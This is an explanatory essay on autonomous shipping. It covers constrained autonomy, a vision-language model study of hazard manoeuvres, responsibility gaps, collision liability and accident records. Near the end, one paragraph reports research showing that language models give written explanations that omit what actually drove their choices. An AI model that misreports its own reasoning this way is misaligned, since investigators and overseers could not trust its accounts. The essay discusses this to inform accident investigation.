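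The Code calls for an alternative means of operating the ship safely if the navigation system fails. A simple second controller could provide it. But the Code does not require a monitor to take control from a navigation system that appears to be working.

### Acting alone only when there is time to call someone

Under constrained autonomy, the program acts alone only within set limits, which must leave the operator enough time to take over. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, also require the interface between people and automation to give the human time to understand the situation and act correctly.

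Rødseth's 2018 paper contrasts this with partial autonomy, in which the automation may be just as capable but nobody has defined its limits. An operator then has to guess when to intervene, and may have to do so at short notice. Rødseth concludes that partial autonomy generally saves no more labour than ordinary automation.

The paper applies the same kind of test as the response deadline, but to the situations the ship could enter next. The program may act alone only if the operator would have enough time to respond in each of those situations that needs a human.

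Suppose another vessel could appear from behind an island 2 nautical miles ahead. If both vessels are travelling at 12 knots, they could meet in five minutes. A 200-metre ship needs about two and a half minutes to turn away, and the operator may take three minutes to respond, for a total of about five and a half minutes. The program therefore has to call the operator before the ship gets that close to the island, without waiting to detect another vessel.

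Limits also make the automation easier to test. A company can't test every combination of traffic, weather and coastline, but it can set the limits to exclude the rarest ones and leave those to people. This is especially useful for programs that learn from examples, because nobody can say in advance exactly what they can do. The drawback is that the operator has to handle the strangest cases after long periods with little to do.

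Rødseth acknowledged that the team had not tested whether constrained autonomy helps operators, and that it was not yet clear how easily engineers could define the limits. The limits Rødseth suggested include the weather, the size of objects the system can reliably identify, and the number and distance of other ships. The crossing with the tug would have been within any reasonable limit on weather or traffic. The barge may have been too small or too low for the program to identify reliably, but the program couldn't have applied a size limit to it after discarding it as clutter.

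Polaris's planned unmanned bridge is a practical version of constrained autonomy. According to ABS's chief technology officer, quoted by MarineLink, the technical difficulty lies in how the navigation system, the ship's design and the conditions interact while the bridge is empty, rather than in any single system. The partners plan to publish their findings as a technical report. Sea trials will still be needed to establish that the ship calls its crew early enough, since a concept study can define when it should call them but can't test whether it does.

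### Announcing a turn, or asking first

An early announcement gives people a chance to object without making the ship wait. The program could show its planned turn to the operator and send it to nearby vessels a few minutes before turning. COLREG already requires a power-driven vessel to sound one short blast when it turns to starboard in sight of another vessel, but it gives that signal as it turns, not beforehand.

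In the crossing with the tug, the announcement would have been most useful to the tug's crew, who knew about the barge. If the program had announced four miles away that the ship would pass half a mile behind the tug, the crew would have had about four and a half minutes to reply before the ship turned at three miles. Someone ashore would still have had to hear the reply, or the program would have had to interpret it. A ship could also treat any reply as a reason to alert its operator and, if there is time, to wait.

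An operator with six ships could get hundreds of turn announcements a day and would soon stop reading most of them. Other crews may also start to rely on the announced track, so an operator who later overrides the turn has to tell them about the change. Reserving announcements for turns that bring the ship close to another vessel would reduce both problems.

Prior approval is stricter, and a company could reserve it for decisions that nobody can reverse. If a channel is too narrow to turn round in, for example, a ship could wait outside until an operator approves its entry. This works because the ship has a safe place to wait and the program can identify the channel on the chart before the ship reaches it.

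*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes four cases that can arise when a ship needs a solution:

- The system detects the problem, and the operator approves its proposal.
- The system detects the problem, but the operator rejects its proposal and steers manually.
- The system detects the problem but has no proposal, so the operator steers manually.
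- Only the operator detects the problem, and steers manually.

Approval is of no use in the last case, because the system does not know that it should ask.

Many decisions also become irreversible gradually. When the cargo ship turned behind the tug, an operator could still easily have corrected the turn, so a rule about irreversible decisions would not have applied. The collision became unavoidable about eleven minutes later, and the program made no new decision then. A designer could have the program ask for confirmation shortly before a collision becomes unavoidable, but the program can only calculate when that will happen for obstacles it has data on.

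### A vision model that chooses a waiting manoeuvre

Conventional navigation programs calculate distances and courses, but they can't interpret flags, signs or fires. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (December 2025), Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret pictures and answer in text, could do this between an alert and a human takeover. They designed their system around a 2024 draft of the MASS Code, which required that people be able to override the navigation system "at all times". The adopted provision on overrides omits that phrase.

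The system takes one picture from a forward camera when an alert sounds. Software identifies the water, draws possible straight paths across it and removes any that come too close to something else. The model then receives the picture with up to 15 numbered paths, plus the option of holding position. It describes the scene, why it matters and what to do, then picks a number. If it doesn't give a valid answer, the vessel holds position. The model chooses only once per alert, and the vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot until a human takes over or the alert clears.

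#### Understanding the scene

Christensen and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 21 settings on 40 harbour scenes. Ten scenes showed a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but the researchers used AI to add the fires and signs to real pictures.

Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a description written by a person. Half of the score was for recognising the hazard, and the rest was for explaining its importance and proposing a suitable action. GPT-5 scored highest, reaching 0.87 in about 30 seconds. More reasoning time doubled the delay without improving its score. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds.

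The averages hide large differences between hazards. Most models did very well on fires and signs, but the best average for the diver's flag was only 0.62. Models often mistook the flag, or a distant person in the water, for a buoy. A barge at night would also look small and inconspicuous, so these mistakes matter more for silent errors than the good results on fires and signs.

#### Choosing a manoeuvre

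At least 11 people rated the possible manoeuvres in each scene. A manoeuvre counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of the raters accepted it. The best system queried GPT-5 three times and used the majority choice, with a delay of about 16 seconds.

| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the raters' best choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, majority of three | 27 of 40 scenes | 19 of 40 |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
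| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The model did better than the simple rules, but with only 40 scenes the uncertainty ranges overlap. The raters did not find its choice acceptable in 13 of the 40 scenes. Describing a danger correctly was much easier for the models than picking a safe path.

In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the chosen manoeuvres had moved the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute. The results ranged between 0.9 metres closer and 19.5 metres further away. Keeping roughly the same course brought the vessel 4.3 metres closer on average. The chosen manoeuvres moved it in the right direction, but a gain of 3.5 metres would make little difference for a cargo ship.

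#### The trial on the water

Christensen and colleagues then ran the whole sequence five times in a Norwegian harbour with a real five-metre vessel, the milliAmpere. Each time, someone raised the alert by hand near a diver's flag, the model chose a path, and a person ashore took over with a joystick and docked the vessel safely. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path. In that time, the vessel covers about 15 metres at 1 knot, while a ship at 12 knots covers about 185 metres.

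The joystick does not give the operator full control at once. The system combines the two commands as

combined command = (1 − *α*) × program + (0.5 + 0.5*α*) × operator

where *α* rises from 0 to 1 while the operator uses the joystick. At first, the program's command still counts in full and the operator's counts half. An operator pushing exactly as hard in the opposite direction cancels the program's command only when *α* reaches one third. The gradual change makes the takeover smoother and lets the program resume if the link fails partway, but a designer would have to keep it very short to satisfy the Code's demand for immediate control.

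All five operators took over safely, although three had never driven a boat. Several were unsure whether the program was acting or only making a suggestion. They found the program's explanations too long, and those who watched the camera image often missed details on the map. They asked for short labels and the vessel's predicted path on the camera image.

The trial did not test whether operators would notice a problem themselves, because the researchers had told them to expect an alert and take over. It also did not test one person supervising several vessels. The study did not cover darkness, rain or glare, and most cargo ships can't hold position as milliAmpere can with its four thrusters. All ten models are now more than a year old, so current ones may well be faster and more accurate.

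The alert is the least tested part. In a small separate test, an automatic detector compared descriptions of new pictures with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary ones. It flagged all ten artificial hazards and about 4 per cent of 100 normal pictures. Since it checks a picture every one or two seconds, it would raise one or two false alerts a minute at that rate, though they would probably come in bursts. It might also miss the tug and its barge, because a description of a small vessel's lights on a clear night would closely resemble many ordinary descriptions. The vision-language model might have recognised the three white lights, but it would have received the picture only after an alert.

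## Who is responsible for what the program did

According to IMO, the MASS Code makes one human master responsible for the safe operation of an autonomous ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* adds that this applies even when the master is not on board.

In the crossing with the tug, the master was ashore and neither chose the turn nor saw the ship make it. Whether it is fair to hold the master responsible depends on what "responsible" means.

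### What the master answers for

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a sea captain to show that "responsible" has several meanings. The captain is responsible for the safety of everyone on board because that is his job. He gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, a civil court holds him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

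Hart's captain is responsible in all of these senses, so using one word for them does little harm. On an autonomous ship, different people may be responsible in different senses, or nobody may be.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Did someone do wrong when they could have known and acted better? | What the person knew and was able to do |
| Criminal guilt | Did someone commit an offence? | Proof of every part of the offence, to a very high standard |
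| Civil liability | Who pays for the loss? | Usually fault, but sometimes a rule that ignores fault |
| Duty to explain | Who has to find out what happened and report it? | The role a person or company has |

The Code gives the master the responsibility that comes with the job. This is fair if the master has the means to do the job, and the Code calls for the master to be able to intervene when necessary. That responsibility alone does not mean the master deserves blame, has committed a crime or must pay for the barge.

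Several people can be master during one voyage, though only one at a time. Suppose one master approves the voyage plan on Monday, another is in charge when the program turns the ship on Thursday, and a third takes over five minutes before the ship hits a barge. The third is the responsible master at the time of the collision but had the least to do with it. The Code is meant to prevent such handovers. It requires that a new master ashore have enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship before taking command. It does not clearly stop one person from being master of several ships at once.

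### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person knows enough about how it behaves and can control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

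In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon committing a war crime and argues that no one can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong target, and they cannot predict the choices of a truly autonomous system. The commander ordered the attack but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths.

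The same elimination may fail for the cargo ship, because the program's mistake was much more predictable than Matthias's argument assumes. The software company may have told its customer to supervise the program, the master did not choose the turn, and nobody can punish a navigation system. But an engineer who knows that the filter removes weak echoes can predict that it will sometimes remove a barge, without knowing which barge or when. If the engineer kept quiet about this, the engineer can be blamed.

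A gap in responsibility can still open if the engineer and the master each know only half of what matters, a split that the tracing condition for meaningful human control rules out. A company can close the gap fairly easily by requiring them to share what they know.

Matthias's argument is stronger for a neural network, because its testers may have no reason to look for a particular weakness. Even then, someone decided to put an imperfectly understood program in charge of a ship.

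### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued that the human operator of an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little real control over. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers.

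One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Many accounts blamed the operators, although their instruments had misled them.

A remote operator is equally exposed to blame. The Code requires operators to be "always" prepared to take over. After the crossing, the company could truthfully say that its operator had a working radio link, full authority and about eleven minutes in which one command would have saved the barge. That account would leave out that the company had given the operator six ships to oversee and a screen that showed a routine turn.

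Operators can be careless, so not everyone who gets the blame is a moral crumple zone. The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, in which an investigator considers whether other competent people would probably have done the same in the same circumstances. The investigator could run this test in a simulator. If 18 out of 20 qualified operators with six ships also missed the tow, it would be unfair to blame the operator on duty, who would deserve much more of the blame if only two missed it.

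### Taking responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that the gap could be filled by a person of sufficiently high standing who agrees beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does, even without any other causal connection to it. Accepting command of an autonomous ship looks similar. Shipping also has a long tradition of masters answering for mistakes that a watch officer makes while the master is asleep.

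The agreement makes it fairer to impose a penalty on the master, but it doesn't make the master guilty of anything. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend doesn't, but has done nothing wrong. The agreement also means little if the master doesn't know what the program gets wrong, or would lose the job by refusing to sail. A company that wants its masters to accept this responsibility should therefore give them a list of the program's known weaknesses and let them refuse a voyage. The Code gives some support to this approach, because under it companies should maintain the principle of the master's overriding authority.

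Masters who answer for a watch officer share the blame with that officer, but a program can't take a share. In the crossing, the best candidates to take it instead are the people who set the filter, approved the program for waters where tugs work, and assigned six ships to one operator. They had plenty of time to think about those decisions.

This reply is convincing for the crossing but won't cover every accident. In a large company, twenty people may each make a small, defensible choice, and the combination may be dangerous. The company can then be responsible as an organisation even though none of its employees did anything very bad.

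Making someone pay regardless of fault is a good way to compensate victims, because nobody has to find a culprit first. But compensation may not satisfy them. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people will still want someone to punish when a robot causes serious harm, and that this increases the risk of scapegoating. Compensation alone therefore doesn't protect the remote operator from becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over.

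### Who pays for the barge

Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* points out that the MASS Code does not address liability. Who is responsible therefore depends on which country's law applies. Suppose the owner of the barge sues in England.

*Remote Controlled and Autonomous Shipping*, by Soyer, Tettenborn and Leloudas, describes English law as of late 2021. Liability for a collision between ships depends on fault, whether or not a ship has a crew. If nobody was at fault, each side bears its own loss, so the barge's owner would get nothing even though the barge did nothing to cause the collision.

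#### The ship's owner

A program can't be negligent in law, so the barge's owner has to find negligence by a person or company. The ship's owner is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures ashore, such as poor training, maintenance or supervision. Assigning six ships to one operator could well count as poor supervision. The courts expect a high standard, and Soyer and colleagues note that even small faults are likely to lead to liability.

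If a separate company runs the remote operations centre, that company is an independent contractor, and shipowners are not normally liable for a contractor's negligence in a collision. The shipowner therefore pays if a watch officer on board fails to keep a proper look-out, but may not have to if a contractor's operator makes the same mistake ashore. Soyer and colleagues call this an indefensible anomaly and want the law to make the owner liable in both cases. Otherwise, an owner could reduce its liability by outsourcing the centre.

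The contractor can itself be liable. If it can retake control in an emergency, it probably has at least some duty to monitor a ship sailing autonomously. It is unclear how much monitoring is enough, because COLREG's look-out rule assumes people on board. Soyer and colleagues propose judging the look-out by what a reasonable controller would see from a properly equipped ship. Under their proposal, the look-out's range should, as far as practicable, be no less than that of a look-out on board. That standard would help the barge's owner, because the camera showed the three white lights and a trained controller would have recognised them.

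#### The limit on what the owner pays

Even a negligent shipowner may not have to pay for the whole loss. An international convention on maritime claims lets owners limit their liability according to the size of the ship. For property claims against a ship of between 2,000 and 30,000 gross tonnage, the current limit *L* is

*L* = 1,510,000 + 604 × (*G* − 2,000)

where *G* is the gross tonnage. The result is in special drawing rights, an international unit based on several major currencies.

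If the cargo ship has a gross tonnage of 30,000, its limit is about 18.4 million units. Suppose the barge was carrying parts for offshore wind turbines, and barge and cargo together were worth 30 million units. Their owners can recover about 61 per cent of their loss from the shipowner and are left 11.6 million short. Claims for death and injury have a separate, higher limit.

Claimants can break the limit on the owner's liability only by proving that the loss resulted from the owner's personal act or omission. The owner must have intended the loss, or have been reckless and known that it would probably result. Soyer and colleagues think this will be virtually impossible to prove when a software error causes the collision. Even failing to install software updates would usually not count as reckless.

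#### The software maker

The barge's owner could also sue the company that wrote the navigation program. Under English law, software writers owe a duty of care to anyone whom a defect is likely to harm. The owner would have to prove that the company wrote or tested the program negligently, for example by never testing it on a tug with a long tow. A manufacturer may escape liability if someone else was likely to inspect the product before use. The software company might therefore cite the flag state's approval, though an inspector who saw only the program's own logs could not have found this fault.

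Software makers cannot limit their liability as shipowners can, so a claim against the maker could cover the missing 11.6 million. Soyer and colleagues warn that makers may face greater liabilities than shipowners, with serious consequences for insurance. A maker could require its customers to reimburse it, which would put the cost back on the shipowner.

| Defendant | What the barge's owner has to prove | Limit on the amount |
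|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | Negligence by the owner or its employees | Yes, and very hard to break |
| Separate company running the remote centre | Negligence in monitoring, training or equipment | Uncertain, though Soyer and colleagues think it should have one |
| Software maker | Negligence in writing or testing the program | None |

A sailor hurt in the collision could also claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes the producer of an unsafe product liable for death or injury even without negligence. The Act covers physical products and not software as such, but faulty software can make the equipment that contains it defective. The Act does not cover damage to commercial property, so it would not help the barge's owner. It is also unclear whether it applies to injuries on the high seas.

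#### The European Union's new directive

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the EU's revised directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December. Some guides give the cutoff as 9 December, the date in the text before the EU corrected it.

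Older products stay under the old liability rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This could matter greatly for ships, since a navigation program may receive updates for decades.

The directive makes claims easier to prove. If a software company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company that deletes or withholds its logs could therefore lose a case it might have won.

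The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) provides compensation only to natural persons, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. An injured sailor could benefit from it, but a company that owns a damaged barge could not. The directive leaves open other claims under national law, such as claims in contract or negligence, but the company would then have to prove fault.

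#### What the IMO Legal Committee has done

Strict liability for shipowners would close the gap for commercial victims as well. English law already imposes it for damage to harbour installations, under an 1847 act that makes a ship's registered owner pay even without fault. If the cargo ship had hit a pier instead of a barge, the pier's owner would not have needed to prove anything about filters, lights or screens. Extending this rule to collisions caused by an autonomous navigation system would be simple for victims, though lawyers would argue about whether the system or a human caused each collision.

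IMO's Legal Committee, which deals with liability conventions, is not close to such a rule. In March 2025 it only agreed to align its road map for autonomous ships with the dates for the MASS Code, the safety code for these ships, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session* (2025). The *LEG 113 Meeting Summary* (2026) from LISCR, which runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that in April 2026 the committee adopted a revised road map but declined to set up a working group at its next session. The committee considered a working group premature before the Maritime Safety Committee had made more progress on the MASS Code.

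The Code's adoption in May removed that reason for waiting. It would make sense to work out liability during the voluntary period, because courts and insurers will otherwise develop their own answers country by country.

### When a failure to act is a crime

A collision in the North Sea shows how criminal law deals with a ship that holds its course towards danger while nobody intervenes, although this ship had a crew. On the morning of 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was at anchor with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. The impact caused an explosion and fire and killed Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old seaman at the Solong's bow. The master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on watch on the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years* (2026).

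On 2 February 2026 a jury in London convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter. Three days later the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. In the sentencing remarks in *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) wrote that the evidence raised two possible explanations for why Motin did nothing. He might have failed to keep a proper look-out and so been unaware of the tanker until about the moment of impact, or he might have known about it, navigated incompetently and raised no alarm.

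Baker had to decide whether Motin had knowingly carried on or had grossly failed to identify the risk, because knowingly carrying on would have been worse and could have led to a longer sentence. Baker preferred the second explanation. Motin had also routinely sailed without the bridge watch alarm, which Baker treated as a sign of complacency, but Baker made no finding that the alarm would have prevented the collision.

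The Solong's master, Motin, was alone on watch over one ship, with windows to look through and a large tanker directly ahead. The remote operator in the crossing had six ships to watch and a display that showed a harmless manoeuvre. A jury that convicted Motin might well acquit that operator, even though both failed to act.

English case law gives the operator a further defence. In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of an optometrist who had not properly examined the back of a boy's eyes and so missed a condition that later killed him. The court held that the risk of death must be obvious from what the defendant knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have revealed. A remote operator who never opened the camera picture could likewise argue that the risk was not obvious from what they knew. The prosecution could answer that leaving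 any large ship unwatched carries an obvious risk of death. That answer is strong against a master alone on a bridge, but weaker against an operator whose employer and flag state approved the arrangement.

Special maritime offences fit remote operators even less well. Soyer and colleagues point out that a master or seaman who endangers ships or people commits an offence only while on board the ship or in its immediate vicinity, which excludes someone controlling a ship off Plymouth from an office in Swansea. A separate offence of neglecting one's duty has no such restriction and would probably cover a remote master, but it might not cover a junior operator, who may not count as a seaman employed in a ship.

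The Department for Transport's *Future of Transport Regulatory Review* lists the view that remote operators should not count as seafarers. If Parliament adopts that view, it should also create offences for remote operators, as Soyer and colleagues suggest. Otherwise, only the master could commit some offences. The review also lists the view that remote centres need not be in the country whose flag the ship flies. That is convenient for companies, but prosecutors may find it very hard to charge an operator who was in another country.

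Remote operators could also lose some protection. In 2025, IMO's Legal Committee adopted guidelines on the fair treatment of seafarers detained abroad on suspicion of a crime, covering matters such as due process and wages. The guidelines may not cover an operator who is not legally a seafarer, even though a country that wants someone to blame may find it easier to pursue the operator than the software company.

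### What the records can show

Whoever answers for the collision, someone first has to establish what happened. Investigators of the crossing would need:

- the original radar and camera data, as well as the program's list of vessels
- the tracks the program considered, and how it scored them
- the exact version of the software and its settings, including the clutter filter
- everything on the operator's screens, with the times of any alerts and commands
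- the centre's staff rota, and what the operator was doing on the other five ships

The last two are easy to overlook, and without them an inquiry could easily blame the operator. The ship's log alone would show that nobody sent a command, but not that the operator was dealing with another ship.

Under the MASS Code, ships must have the voyage data recorders that international rules already require on larger ships, and companies should be able to protect data on board during an accident and retrieve it afterwards. A remote centre should keep the data it uses, produces, sends or receives in tamper-proof storage. The ship's log should let investigators reconstruct automated decisions, but the Code does not list the software version and settings among the data to keep, and adding them would be sensible.

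The minimum storage time of 30 days is long enough when everyone knows about an accident at once and the company saves the data, but it may be too short for later claims. A claimant normally has two years to sue over a collision, and the shipowner might not make a claim against the software maker until that case is over. By then, data from earlier voyages that could show the program had missed other barges may be gone.

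#### What happened, and why

A complete log of the crossing would show what the program recorded and did, but not why it recorded one vessel when there were two. Investigators could find out by replaying the original data through the same software and changing one thing at a time. They could strengthen the barge's echo until the program kept it, or move the three lights apart until the program stopped merging them. If the program kept the barge when they weakened the filter slightly, the filter's original setting would be a cause of the error.

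They would still not know why an engineer had chosen that setting, which would be explained in test reports, design documents and perhaps emails. The engineer may have had a good reason, such as stopping the ship from swerving around waves. The Code helps by requiring software to be auditable and traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it. The duty to explain therefore extends well beyond the master's report to several companies.

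A large neural network is harder to explain. Replaying the data can show which details of a picture changed its output, but the reason may be spread across millions of internal values that have no obvious meaning. The Code says software should be explainable for all decision-making processes. It describes this mainly as staff understanding the technology and how it was developed, so a company could comply without being able to explain why a ship made a particular turn.

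A program's written reasons do not reliably show why it acted. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose option A on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A vision-language model that picks a ship's path might likewise give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. Investigators should treat such text as evidence of what the operator read, and test separately what caused the choice.

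Human decisions can be just as hard to explain. The Solong trial had video of the collision and sound from both ships' recorders, but the judge still had to choose between two accounts of what the master was thinking. If the company has kept the right version of a program, investigators can run it through the same incident thousands of times with the other ship in different places, which they can't do with a human master.
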